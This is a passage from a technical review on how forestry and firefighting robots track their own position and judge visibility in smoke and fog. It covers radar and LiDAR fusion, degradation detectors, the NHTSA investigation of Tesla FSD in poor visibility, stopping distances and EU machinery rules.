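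## Combining sensors to track the robot's own position

A robot needs to know its own position to place a detected person or stump on a map, follow a planned route and find its way back out of smoke. Satellite positioning is usually enough in open country but is less dependable under trees. In *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) report on driving a half-tonne robot through a Canadian boreal forest over twelve months. They call reliance on satellites there precarious because dense or snow-laden canopies block the line of sight, the satellites are low on the horizon and ice builds up on the receivers.

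The usual substitute is odometry, which estimates the robot's motion step by step from its own sensors. Errors accumulate because each step starts from the previous estimate. The simplest version in the forest test counted wheel turns and took the robot's orientation from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation without needing a view of the surroundings. It drifted by an average of 3.6% of the distance travelled, partly because the wheels slipped on steep ground.

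Smoke doesn't affect wheels or an IMU, so tracking with these sensors alone is the baseline for judging a camera, LiDAR or radar. In the forest, without smoke, the LiDAR methods were more accurate than this baseline. The best of three camera-based odometry methods drifted by 8.7%.

### How a camera and an IMU track motion together

Visual-inertial odometry combines a camera with an IMU. The software picks out small, distinctive points in one image, such as the fork of a branch, and finds them again in the next. It also adds up the IMU's readings between the two images to predict how the robot has moved, and so where each point should appear. It then adjusts its estimate of the robot's motion to shrink the gap between the predicted and observed positions.

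In a picture 640 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree lens, a branch 10 m ahead and 2 m to the right appears 111 pixels to the right of the centre. After the robot drives 1 m forward, the branch appears at 123 pixels. If the software had calculated a movement of 1.1 m from the IMU readings, it would have predicted a position 1.4 pixels further to the right. A gap that small could be noise for a single point, but if many points have matching gaps, the software can correct the 10 cm error.

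A camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) each make up for a weakness of the other. *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (Stone, Petersen and Peterson, 2026) explains that cameras observe the surroundings with little drift but give no scale in metres. A scene twice as large, crossed at twice the speed, would produce the same pictures. The IMU provides this scale but drifts. While the camera works, the software can also estimate the IMU's biases, which are small, slowly changing errors in its readings.

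### When smoke hides the points or moves them

Smoke lowers the contrast of a picture, so fewer points stand out, and some that do are misleading. The ragged edge of a plume can look like a distinctive point, but it moves with the wind. If a plume 5 m away drifts sideways at 1 m per second, its edge crosses the picture at 111 pixels per second, just as a fixed object at that distance would if the robot were sliding sideways at 1 m per second.

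Some systems compare the brightness of small patches instead of matching points. They assume that a patch keeps its brightness from one picture to the next, but according to *FIRE-LIVWO*, smoke breaks that assumption. *Benchmarking Visual-Inertial Odometry in Subterranean Environments* (2026) describes similar effects in underground conditions, where fewer usable points and more false matches can lead to lost tracking or a corrupted map.

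Once the camera contributes nothing, the position depends on the IMU alone. A constant error b in the measured acceleration leads, after t seconds, to a position error of

½·b·t².

With b = 0.05 m/s², the error is 2.5 m after 10 seconds and 90 m after a minute. A small error in the estimated tilt can cause a larger position error, because an accelerometer also registers gravity, which the software has to subtract. If the estimated tilt is wrong by one degree, 0.17 m/s² of gravity is left over as a false horizontal acceleration, and the position is off by 8.6 m after 10 seconds. Both starting errors are illustrative. Wheel counters help a ground robot a lot because they measure speed directly, so the error grows roughly in proportion to distance travelled.

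*ICD-Net* (2025) simulated a camera failure by replacing some frames in its test recordings with black ones. VINS-Fusion, an established visual-inertial program, did not check image quality and kept computing positions from the black frames. It lost track completely and drifted severely. Adding a neural network that predicts movement from IMU data kept the track consistent.

Real obscurants have a similar effect. Michalczyk (2026), in *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation*, found that visual-inertial odometry diverged almost immediately in dense artificial fog because it couldn't track any points. Odometry from a radar and an IMU kept working. *Not Losing Your Way* (2026) proposes adding visible features to the scene when a drone's surroundings have too few. This wouldn't help much in smoke, which would hide the new features too.

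### Giving each sensor a weight

Most of the systems below treat position tracking as a weighted least-squares problem. Let x stand for everything the software has to estimate, including the robot's position, orientation, velocity and IMU biases. Each measurement i has a residual r_i(x), the difference between the actual reading and the reading the sensor would have given if x were correct. The software looks for the x that minimizes

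Σ r_i(x)² / σ_i²,

where σ_i is the expected error of measurement i. Doubling σ_i cuts the weight of that measurement to a quarter. The prediction from the IMU enters the sum as one more term.

Suppose the IMU prediction correctly places a robot 10.0 m along a track, with an expected error of 0.5 m, but echoes from smoke lead the LiDAR software to place it at 8.0 m. With the LiDAR's usual expected error of 0.1 m, the combined estimate is 8.08 m, which is wrong by almost 2 m. If the software raises the LiDAR's expected error to 2 m, the combined estimate becomes 9.88 m, and the error falls to 12 cm.

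Lowering a degraded sensor's weight reduces the error it causes but adds no information. If the weights of the camera and the LiDAR both fall to nearly zero, the estimate depends almost entirely on the IMU and drifts as described above. Reweighting therefore helps for long only if a sensor other than the IMU still works.

The weights can also differ between points from the same sensor. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (Dharmadhikari, Khedekar et al., 2026) presents software for drones and walking robots that uses a Cauchy function to reduce the influence of radar points that don't fit. In its standard form, the function multiplies a point's weight by 1/(1 + (r/c)²), where r is the point's residual and c sets how large a residual is still acceptable. A point whose residual is ten times c keeps about 1% of its weight.

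This works as long as most of the points are right. If a broad plume supplied most of a camera's points and they all drifted the same way, a rule like this could discard the few points on real trees.

### Working out velocity from radar

Radar can fill the gap because, as described earlier, it measures the radial speed of every point as well as its distance. For an object that stands still, that speed comes entirely from the robot's own motion:

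s_i = u_i · v.

Here v is the robot's velocity, u_i is a vector of length 1 pointing from the radar to object i, and s_i is the speed at which the radar and the object approach each other. One object gives only the part of the velocity that points towards it. Two objects in different directions give the full horizontal velocity, and a third above or below their plane adds the vertical part.

Suppose a tree straight ahead approaches at 1.50 m per second and a tree 60 degrees to the left approaches at 1.01 m per second. The tree ahead gives the robot's forward speed, which accounts for 0.75 m per second of the other tree's approach (1.50 × cos 60°) and leaves 0.26 m per second. Dividing that remainder by sin 60° gives a sideways speed of 0.30 m per second to the left. The robot is sliding sideways, which its wheel counters might not register.

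The directions need to be well spread. An error of 0.03 m per second in the speed towards the left-hand tree causes an error of about the same size in the sideways speed. If that tree were only 5 degrees from the one ahead, the same error would make the sideways speed wrong by 0.34 m per second. Errors of 0.03 m per second are realistic, because that is the speed resolution of the small radars in the tunnel tests by Mukherjee and colleagues.

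When the robot turns, a radar mounted away from its centre swings round with it, so the software has to subtract this motion using the IMU's rotation readings. It also has to exclude moving objects, whose speeds would distort the result.

The method avoids matching one sparse, flickering radar scan to the next, but it still drifts because the software adds up speeds to get a position. A constant speed error of 0.03 m per second puts the position off by 1.8 m after a minute. The heading comes mainly from the IMU, and a heading error of 2 degrees shifts the position sideways by 3.5 m for every 100 m travelled.

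Both of Boxan and colleagues' radar methods did worse than the wheels and IMU, and one drifted by about 13%. Both methods matched scans from a rotating radar that measures only in a flat plane. According to Michalczyk, this type of radar typically doesn't measure speed, so the results are weak evidence against the Doppler method.

### Switching to radar when smoke arrives

The clearest measurement in outdoor smoke comes from *AF-RLIO*. The system normally tracks the robot's position with LiDAR and an IMU, but switches to radar and the IMU when fewer than 1% of the LiDAR points form recognizable features for some time. Before switching, it builds a separate radar map, because matching sparse radar points to a LiDAR map could fail. The researchers compared the system's position estimates with those from a precise satellite receiver for the drive among smoke generators described earlier.

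| System | Position error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| FAST-LIO2 (LiDAR and IMU) | 12.8 m |
| Radar and IMU | 0.67 m |
| LiDAR, radar and IMU, always combined | 0.63 m |
| AF-RLIO (switches) | 0.55 m |

Nearly all of the improvement over the LiDAR baseline comes from adding a radar. Switching improved on constant fusion by another 8 cm, which is too little to mean much in a single recording.

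Tests of the same system, AF-RLIO, on recorded drives are better evidence for switching. In a snowy scene where LiDAR worked well, FAST-LIO2 and AF-RLIO both had an error of 2.8 m. Constant fusion with radar had an error of 11.5 m, because the radar's coarse data made a good estimate worse. On a drive through a tunnel, the error was 21.7 m for FAST-LIO2, 5.1 m for constant fusion and 2.6 m for AF-RLIO.

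AF-RLIO also adjusts the weight it gives to satellite positions. It compares the movement and speed they imply with its own estimates, then gives a position full weight if the two agree, gradually less as they diverge, and none if they disagree badly. On a drive through a tunnel, the system failed when it always used the satellite data. The error was 22.8 m with a simple accept-or-reject rule and 2.3 m with gradual weighting. A forest track that runs in and out of dense canopy might interrupt satellite reception in a similar way, so a poor satellite position could be worse for a robot there than none.

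*FIRE-LIVWO* instead decides when to switch from the camera image, using the transmittance check mentioned earlier. It estimates transmittance with the dark channel prior and averages it over the image. When the average is 0.4 or less, it relies less on the camera and adds the radar's Doppler speeds. During a drive through coal-mine tunnels, the average was 0.88 in clear air and 0.02 in the densest smoke. The paper places the switch 10 m along the route, which is inconsistent with the average of 0.66 it reports there, well above the threshold.

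A long, smooth tunnel causes a different problem, because LiDAR measures the distance to the walls but not progress along them. When the software detects this, it also uses the wheel speeds. The robot drove at 0.3 m per second along roughly 280 m of tunnel, and the researchers compared its position estimates with 20 surveyed points.

| Sensors in addition to LiDAR, camera and IMU | Average position error |
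|---|---|
| Radar and wheels | 5.7 m |
| Radar | 15.4 m |
| Wheels | failed in the smoke |
| None | 24.0 m |

The full system clearly did best, and only its estimated track reached the end of the tunnel. In the last two rows, the version with wheel data failed soon after entering the smoke, while the version without it kept running but drifted badly. Extra wheel data shouldn't make smoke harder to cross, so the outcome probably depended partly on chance, and one drive isn't enough to show how often the full system would get through. The 5.7 m figure also includes driving outside smoke. Only the first tunnel was smoky, and the wheel data helped mainly in the bare, smoke-free one at the end.

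### Where radar does badly

Dharmadhikari and colleagues tested their software with different sets of sensors in two tunnels, over a frozen lake and on a university campus. On the campus, someone carried the sensors through a room filled with dense fog. The table gives the average position error, or "Failed" if that error exceeded 5%.

| Sensors, always with an IMU | Fyllingsdal tunnel, 1,275 m | Runehamar tunnel, 1,444 m | Frozen lake, 826 m | Campus with fog, 670 m |
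|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | failed | 7.2 m | 18.7 m | failed |
| Camera | failed | failed | 7.7 m | failed |
| Radar | 21.5 m | failed | 10.2 m | 14.1 m |
| LiDAR and radar | 3.9 m | 7.1 m | 10.6 m | 7.3 m |
| LiDAR, radar and camera | 3.9 m | 7.0 m | 10.0 m | 8.3 m |

In the fog, the LiDAR returned almost no points and the camera images were useless, so the position estimate relied on radar. Adding the LiDAR still roughly halved the total error because it worked well before and after the foggy room. Adding the camera made the result slightly worse.

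In the Runehamar tunnel, by contrast, radar and IMU alone failed because the drone flew fast and the radar received few echoes, while the rough walls gave the LiDAR plenty to match. Over the frozen lake, the radar often returned fewer than three points per scan, mostly from the ice directly below. Two points are too few for software that first calculates a complete velocity, so Dharmadhikari and colleagues enter each point into the least-squares sum separately, which lets even a single echo add some information. OpenVINS, an existing program that uses only a camera and an IMU, was the most accurate method over the lake, with an error of 2.0 m. A wide clearing might cause a milder shortage of radar points.

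AF-RLIO failed in all four places, including the foggy campus, although it had done well among the smoke generators. Dharmadhikari and colleagues attribute the failure in the fog to its matching of radar scans, which is difficult with radars as small as theirs. In its own smoke test, AF-RLIO used a radar with a range of about 200 m. Whether switching to radar works therefore depends on the radar, and results from a good one may not hold for a cheap one.

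The team also adjusted some settings by hand for the comparison, using a different quality threshold for the camera in fog and changing several noise settings for the lake. The combination of LiDAR and radar needed no special setting for fog, which is one reason the team uses it for most of its autonomous missions.

Adding radars can make the position estimate worse. Mukherjee and colleagues drove their robot along a 26 m L-shaped path in a tunnel and calculated its position with different numbers of radars. In clear air the errors were about 0.97 m with one radar, 1.03 m with two, 2.33 m with four and 3.98 m with all six (assuming the published figures are in metres). The team attributes the increase to inconsistent or degraded measurements that extra radars can add.

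Their own method tries to exclude such measurements. It has five inputs, one from the LiDAR and four from different sets of radars. Five filters each leave out a different input, and the software compares their results with the result of a filter that uses all five. It combines only the results whose difference falls within a band that it recalculates at every step. In clear air the method's error was 2.17 m, which was lower than the 2.99 m for ordinary fusion but higher than the error for the front radar alone, which was less than 1 m. All four radar sets include that front radar, so mud on its cover could corrupt four of the five inputs at once.

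The team repeated the drive in light and dense smoke. The LiDAR's track got worse in smoke, and in dense smoke the combined estimate relied mostly on the radars. The combined estimate matched tape measurements of the path's straight and curved parts reasonably well. There are no error figures for the smoky runs, so the tests support the claim that the method keeps working in smoke but can't establish how accurate it is there.

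### Thermal cameras in place of colour cameras

A thermal camera can replace the colour camera in visual-inertial odometry. Stone and colleagues flew a drone at 30 m per second with a thermal camera, an IMU, a laser rangefinder, a barometer and a magnetometer. After 3.1 km, its estimated position was off by 31.5 m, or 1.0% of the distance.

Thermal images have little texture, and they blur because each pixel takes 5 to 15 milliseconds to respond to a change in heat. The shutter corrections described earlier also leave the IMU uncorrected for 0.25 to 1 second, which can cause significant drift at 30 m/s. The drift would hardly matter for a slow forestry machine, since an acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² adds only 2.5 cm of position error in a second.

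The published flight results don't include smoke. The system estimates scale partly from the laser rangefinder, which could return a false distance if there is a plume below the drone. Near a fire, glowing smoke could create moving points in the thermal image, as a visible plume does in a colour image.

### Machine-made smoke, and people the software ignores

Much of the smoke in these tests came from machines. AF-RLIO's robot drove among smoke generators, Michalczyk used artificial fog, and Mukherjee and colleagues used a theatrical fog machine with water-based fluid. The difference between machine fog and real smoke hardly matters for radar, but a LiDAR or camera may fail at a different density in wood smoke, as noted earlier, so a robot with a switching threshold that suits machine fog could switch too early or too late. Tests in machine fog also don't show how well a thermal camera would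 work in hot smoke.

Good position tracking doesn't make a robot safe around people. Tracking needs fixed objects, so the software treats anything that moves as a source of error. AF-RLIO looks for clusters of moving radar points, which often come from pedestrians, and deletes the LiDAR points close to them. The Cauchy weighting in the Unified Autonomy Stack likewise suppresses moving objects. These steps filter out a person walking in front of the robot, so a people detector has to receive the sensor data before filtering.

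These filters keep a person who is lying still, but only as a fixed point like a rock. A robot can also track its position with almost no view ahead. In the fog-filled room on the campus, a few radar echoes from walls and furniture were enough to maintain the position estimate, even though the LiDAR and the camera could not have shown a person standing there.

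## Detecting that visibility has become too poor

A robot can track its position accurately in smoke that hides every person from its camera, so accurate tracking does not show that it is safe to keep driving. To judge that, the robot needs a degradation detector, a component that checks during operation whether a sensor's data are still reliable.

The task is difficult because a missed object leaves nothing to check. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* that a missed vehicle has no box to score. The road detectors described earlier could therefore have a low calibration error at night while missing many people. A detector can also be highly confident in a wrong label. In one night scene, Faster R-CNN drew a box almost exactly around a train but labelled it a bus with a confidence of 0.999.

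### Signals that do not depend on the boxes

The contrast of the picture, or an optical depth estimated from it, is the simplest signal. A machine could compare it with a tested limit, such as the critical optical depth in the dust-chamber experiment. To take an example with illustrative numbers, suppose a harvester carries a black and white board 5 m in front of its camera. If the two halves differ by 150 brightness levels in clear air and 129 in smoke, 86% of the direct light is getting through, and the optical range is about 100 m. An error of three levels either way in the smoke reading would put the estimated range anywhere from 86 to 117 m.

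Shade causes a larger error. Halving the light on the board halves the difference between its two sides, so a shaded board in clear air would look like one in fog with an optical range of 22 m. The black half can help to distinguish shade from fog, because airlight brightens it while shade darkens it. But the board covers only the first 5 m, so a plume 10 m away doesn't change the reading. Software can instead estimate transmittance over the whole picture, as one of the smoke-triggered switches for position tracking does, but the average may hide a small, dense plume with a person behind it.

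Unfamiliar network features are another possible sign of poor visibility. Hsu and Jian could measure how much dense smoke changed a network's features because they had a clear frame of the same scene. A moving robot has no such frame, so it would have to compare its features with those from its training pictures. Fresh snow or an unfamiliar kind of forest might change the features as much as smoke does, causing a false alarm. A missed warning is more dangerous, and could happen if the detector was trained on foggy pictures, because its features in fog may look familiar even when it misses people there.

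Li and colleagues list related methods that estimate a detector's performance on unlabelled images. One measures how consistent the detector's predictions are, and another measures how stable its boxes remain when some features are switched off. These methods assess a set of images, so they may react too slowly to a plume that arrives within seconds. The stability test also can't account for objects the detector missed, because they have no boxes to test.

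Disagreement between sensors can reveal that one has missed a person. If a radar finds a person where the camera finds nothing, at least one of them is wrong. In the earlier example of fog in which a camera misses 50% of people and a LiDAR independently misses 60%, only one of the two sensors finds 50 out of 100 people. Both find another 20 and both miss the remaining 30, so it is weak evidence of an empty track when neither sensor detects anyone. When nobody is nearby, the robot can still compare how many trunks each sensor finds. If the camera suddenly finds half as many trunks as the radar, it probably can't be relied on to find people either.

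Engineers can also test the detector beforehand and store a map of the conditions it can handle. The robot then measures the current conditions and checks them against the map. Engineers can identify missed objects during testing because they know what the test pictures contain, but the method depends on the quality of those pictures and on how accurately the robot measures conditions.

### How ALONSO maps a detector's limits

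ALONSO, the system that Li and colleagues built, makes such maps for vehicle detectors. It uses F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of correct boxes, FP the number of false boxes and FN the number of missed objects. A detector that finds 60 of 100 vehicles and draws 20 false boxes has an F1 of 120/180, or 0.67.

Li and colleagues required an F1 of at least 0.65. They chose this threshold because it was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached in clear air, so it isn't a safety limit. A detector that found 49 of 100 vehicles would pass if it drew no false boxes. A machine working near people would need a separate requirement for recall.

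The test pictures were all 7,481 labelled images in KITTI, a collection of street scenes from Germany. Software estimated the distance of each pixel and added fog, darkness, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground, each at nine levels from 0 to 1. In the fog formula, level 0.5 corresponds to an optical range of 100 m and level 1 to 50 m. The streets and vehicles stayed the same, so only the added conditions could change the score.

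| Detector | F1, clear air | F1, fog 0.5 and darkness 1 | Conditions passed, of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

YOLO11s scored best in clear air, but it was the only model to fall below the requirement in this mix of fog and darkness. It missed by just 0.007, and such reversals were unusual. Across all conditions, YOLO11s passed where Faster R-CNN failed in 769 cases, while the opposite happened in only 28. A clear-air ranking is therefore a fair first guess here, but it can't show which conditions are exceptions. RT-DETR-L's count is low partly because it started only 0.05 above the requirement.

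Three weather factors with nine levels each make 729 combinations, and each test means running the detector on the whole set of pictures. ALONSO reduces the work with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of an untested combination from tests of similar ones and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. The probability that a combination passes is

p = Φ((μ − 0.65) / s),

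where μ is the estimated score, s is its uncertainty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product p(1 − p) is largest when a pass and a failure are equally likely, and close to zero when the outcome is almost certain. ALONSO adds up this product over all untested combinations and picks the test that should reduce the sum most.

In one run with YOLO11s in fog and darkness, the estimated score after seven tests was 0.658 for fog level 0.5 and darkness level 0.875, with an uncertainty of 0.078 and a 54% chance of a pass. ALONSO tested this combination next. About 84% of the test's expected benefit lay in what it would reveal about other combinations. The detector failed with a score of 0.643. Seven tests later, ALONSO tested slightly thinner fog, level 0.375, at the same darkness, and the detector passed with 0.668. The limit at this darkness lies between these two fog levels, at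 an optical range of roughly 108 m.

For the three-factor maps, ALONSO tested an average of 69 of the 729 combinations before stopping. In 188 of 190 runs, the map misjudged at most 5% of the true failures and at most 5% of the true passes. Both exceptions involved Faster R-CNN, which failed in only six combinations in one case and 13 in the other. Each map missed one of these rare failures.

Most of the reduction in tests seems to come from choosing tests near the limit, whichever formula chooses them. ALONSO needed 68 tests on average to reach and maintain the same accuracy, while two existing selection methods needed 69 and 76. Random selection did so in only 58 of 190 runs.

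### Using a map for another detector or another place

A map made for one detector can't safely be used for another. With a fixed testing schedule, predictions based on a detector's own map were wrong 0.95% of the time. When Li and colleagues substituted another detector's map, the error rose to 34.5%. Shifting a shared map up or down to suit each detector still left an error of 12.3%, because the detectors differ in how they respond to each kind of weather, not just in their overall level. By the same logic, an engineer who retrains a robot's detector should test its limits again.

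Applying a map to a new view is easier, though still unreliable. Li and colleagues held back individual pictures from 40 recorded drives and predicted which weather conditions the detector could handle in each. Their software used a clear picture of the new view and results from similar views on the same drive. Its predictions were right for 78% of the conditions, compared with 66% when it applied the drive's average to every view. After four tests on the new view, accuracy rose to 82%.

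The remaining errors matter more than the average. Among the conditions in which the detector failed, the software wrongly passed 22% before the four tests and 16% after them. A robot that relied on the software would still drive in about one in six of the conditions it should avoid. The four tests also require a person to label the true boxes in the new picture first, so a robot couldn't run them by itself on arriving at a new stand of trees.

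Li and colleagues do not establish whether the maps still work in natural weather or on a new route. The images had no smoke plumes, and the score counted only vehicles at least 25 pixels tall. A version for forests would need to include people, tree trunks and real smoke.

For any weather setting on the maps, ALONSO calculates how much worse conditions can become before the detector falls below the requirement. A slow machine could still use this margin to begin slowing down before it reached the limit.

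### The Tesla investigation

The largest public case about a degradation detector concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the case in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

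NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which the agency must complete before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. NHTSA's opening document for the analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is reviewing another six incidents.

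Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when its cameras were degraded. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software didn't recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the object detector and the degradation detector had failed together.

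Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated software. Its summary closing the earlier stage also includes Tesla's public statement that a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if it does, fog and dust would still reduce the light reaching the camera from the object and add airlight.

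Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defends the camera-only design. In messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he conceded that a high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone but wrote that none existed at the time. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal and made the car less safe. The street tests by Hu and colleagues give this argument some support in light fog but contradict it in dense fog.

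In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* put 24 sets of questions to Tesla. The agency wants to know how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognize poor visibility and alert the driver. It also asks why Tesla changed a degradation alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and it asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek says the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but its contents aren't public, so this is a guess from the title.

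The case was still open on August 6, 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to complete eight of its answers, including those about the radar document and the individual crashes.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate for poor visibility, because the public documents don't show how far the cars drove in those conditions. The count may also be too low, since NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data labelling could have led to under-reporting. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, part of its online safety dashboard, that its fleet-wide studies don't control for weather or lighting, so they can't provide the rate either.

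A supervised car differs from a robot mainly in that a human driver has to respond to the warning. A driver at 20 m/s (72 km/h) who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 59 m to stop. At that speed, the car covers 59 m in about three seconds, so an alert immediately before a crash comes too late for the driver to stop. According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

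An unattended robot has no driver to alert, so its degradation detector has to slow or stop the robot directly. If the detector misses the smoke, nobody is aboard to notice it. However, most ground robots move slowly enough to stop within a few metres.

### How fast a robot can go

A robot should be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably finds a person. Call this sight distance S, the speed v, the total reaction time t and the braking deceleration a. With a safety margin m, the condition is

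v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ S − m.

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for speed gives the maximum:

v = a·(√(t² + 2(S − m)/a) − t).

The table is based on a 2 m margin and a person standing still. The reaction times and decelerations are illustrative, and the last column represents weak grip on wet ground.

| Sight distance | 1 s reaction, braking at 2 m/s² | 2 s reaction, braking at 2 m/s² | 1 s reaction, braking at 1 m/s² |
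|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| 10 m | 4.0 m/s | 2.9 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
| 20 m | 6.7 m/s | 5.4 m/s | 5.1 m/s |
| 40 m | 10.5 m/s | 9.0 m/s | 7.8 m/s |

A person walking towards the machine at 1.5 m per second keeps closing the gap until the machine has stopped, which leaves it less room to brake. With the values in the first speed column, this lowers the maximum speed from 4.0 to 2.7 m per second at a sight distance of 10 m, and from 2.0 to 0.8 m per second at 5 m.

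Sight distance can be much shorter than optical range. Suppose a detector finds people reliably up to an optical depth of 1.0, where the drone detector discussed earlier had lost 13% of its stricter score. An optical range of 30 m then gives a sight distance of 10 m, and a range of 15 m gives 5 m. A forest machine needs its own measured limit for detecting people, including those who are crouching or partly hidden, because the formula fails if the first detection comes late. At 4 m per second, the machine travels another 4 m during each second of missed detections.

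The degradation detector adds delay. If it averages two seconds of images to avoid reacting to a passing wisp, a robot at 1.5 m per second travels 3 m into the smoke before it responds. A robot that can see the plume from outside should therefore slow down before entering it. It can also use two thresholds, slowing as soon as visibility falls below the lower one and speeding up only after it has stayed above the higher one for some time. This prevents the robot from repeatedly braking and accelerating in a patchy plume.

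False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. Suppose visibility is too poor in 1% of working minutes, and the detector catches 95% of them but also raises an alarm in 2% of the good minutes. In 10,000 minutes it raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. If about two-thirds of the machine's stops are unnecessary, the crew may well turn the detector off. NHTSA is asking about the same trade-off in Tesla's software, including whether changes to reduce needless braking in poor visibility caused more missed hazards.

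### Slowing, stopping and handing over

Slowing down is usually the best response when the sight distance has shrunk but the robot still finds people within it. It doesn't help when the robot can't find a person at any distance, for example where a low sun has saturated part of the image. The robot then has to stop, turn away or rely on a sensor that the glare doesn't affect.

Stopping isn't always safe. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so we don't know whether poor visibility played a part.

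Near a fire, a stopped machine may burn or block a crew's way out. A fire front moving at 0.5 m per second covers 100 m in 200 seconds, which leaves little time to retrieve the machine. A drone that stops and hovers in smoke uses up its battery without improving its view.

The robot may therefore need to retreat along the route it came by, which it has already mapped. Radar can track its position there even if the cameras show nothing. But a firefighter may have moved onto the route since the robot passed, and radar may miss someone who is lying down. The robot should therefore go back slowly, which keeps it in danger longer. Sixty metres takes 40 seconds at 1.5 m per second and two minutes at 0.5 m per second. Before the robot enters the smoke, engineers or operators must limit how far it can go in, based on how long it would need to get out.

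Heat limits the choice of route as well, and smoke can blind the cameras on which the radiation map by Wagner and colleagues depends.

Handing control to a person works only if that person has a better view than the robot. A remote operator watching the same smoke-obscured video doesn't have one, although a thermal or radar display may help. Taking over also takes time, and if an operator needs ten seconds to understand the situation, a robot moving at 1.5 m per second travels 15 m in the meantime. Where stopping is safe, the robot should stop before handing over control. Near a fire, it must be able to retreat without the operator, because the radio link may fail too.

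### What machinery rules require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation was adopted in 2023 and applies from January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines to work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, or both. A forest is hard to enclose, so most forestry robots would have to depend on detection.

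The regulation doesn't set a minimum recall or optical range. The manufacturer has to assess the risks and show that the machine is safe in its intended conditions, including smoke or dust if it is meant to work in them. A measured sight distance for people would be much better evidence than an average mAP.

The regulation also provides for a human supervisor, whom the machine must alert to dangerous situations that require intervention. The machine must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. The supervisor may stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position, but only with a direct or indirect view of the area where it moves and works and while its protective devices are operational. When the machine most needs to be moved, thick smoke can block that view and disable the protective devices at the same time.

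## Evidence from forests

Manufacturers have little forest data with which to show that a forestry robot detects people in smoke. The best forest measurements compare a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, but only in clear air. The largest set of forest images with real smoke lacks true distances for checking a network's estimates. Robots and drones work in forests and at wildfires, mostly under human control or supervision, but their operators have published few results.

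### What trees, leaves and dirt do to the sensors

Tree trunks look alike, which causes errors in software that matches points between pictures. A stereo camera takes two pictures side by side and calculates distance from the shift between them:

Z = f·B / d.

A stereo camera calculates the distance to a stem as Z = fB/d, where Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the two lenses and d is the stem's shift between the two images, in pixels. With f = 400 and lenses 25 cm apart, a stem 10 m away shifts by 10 pixels. In a dense stand of young trees, an identical stem 25 cm to one side appears 10 pixels from the first in each image. If the software matches one stem in the left image with the other in the right, it calculates a shift of 20 pixels or zero and places the stem 5 m away or infinitely far away.

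Thin branches may be missing from depth images. A branch 2 cm thick and 5 m away is about one pixel wide in an image 480 pixels wide from a 90-degree lens. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) describes a drone with a stereo camera of that resolution, whose raw depth images often lack such branches. The drone's software fills in missing pixels before it checks whether a path is safe. *Low-Cost Stereo Vision for Robust 3D Positioning of Thin Radiata Pine Branches* (2026) found that a stereo network tuned on street scenes did not transfer to thin branches. That test used 71 pairs of indoor images, so it didn't include wind, changing light or a dense canopy.

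Dappled light adds edges that don't belong to any object. If sunlit bark is ten times as bright as shaded bark, the edge of a sun patch is much stronger than the edge between a shaded trunk and the shaded ground behind it. The patches also move when wind moves the leaves.

Many real objects in a forest lack a clear edge. *ForestSim* (Wagle, Chen and Liu, 2026) describes scenes in which neighbouring objects almost merge. Unclear edges make the labels uncertain too, which limits how much a score can mean. If a label extends 5 cm too far on each side of a trunk 30 cm wide, a network that outlines the trunk perfectly gets an IoU of only 75%.

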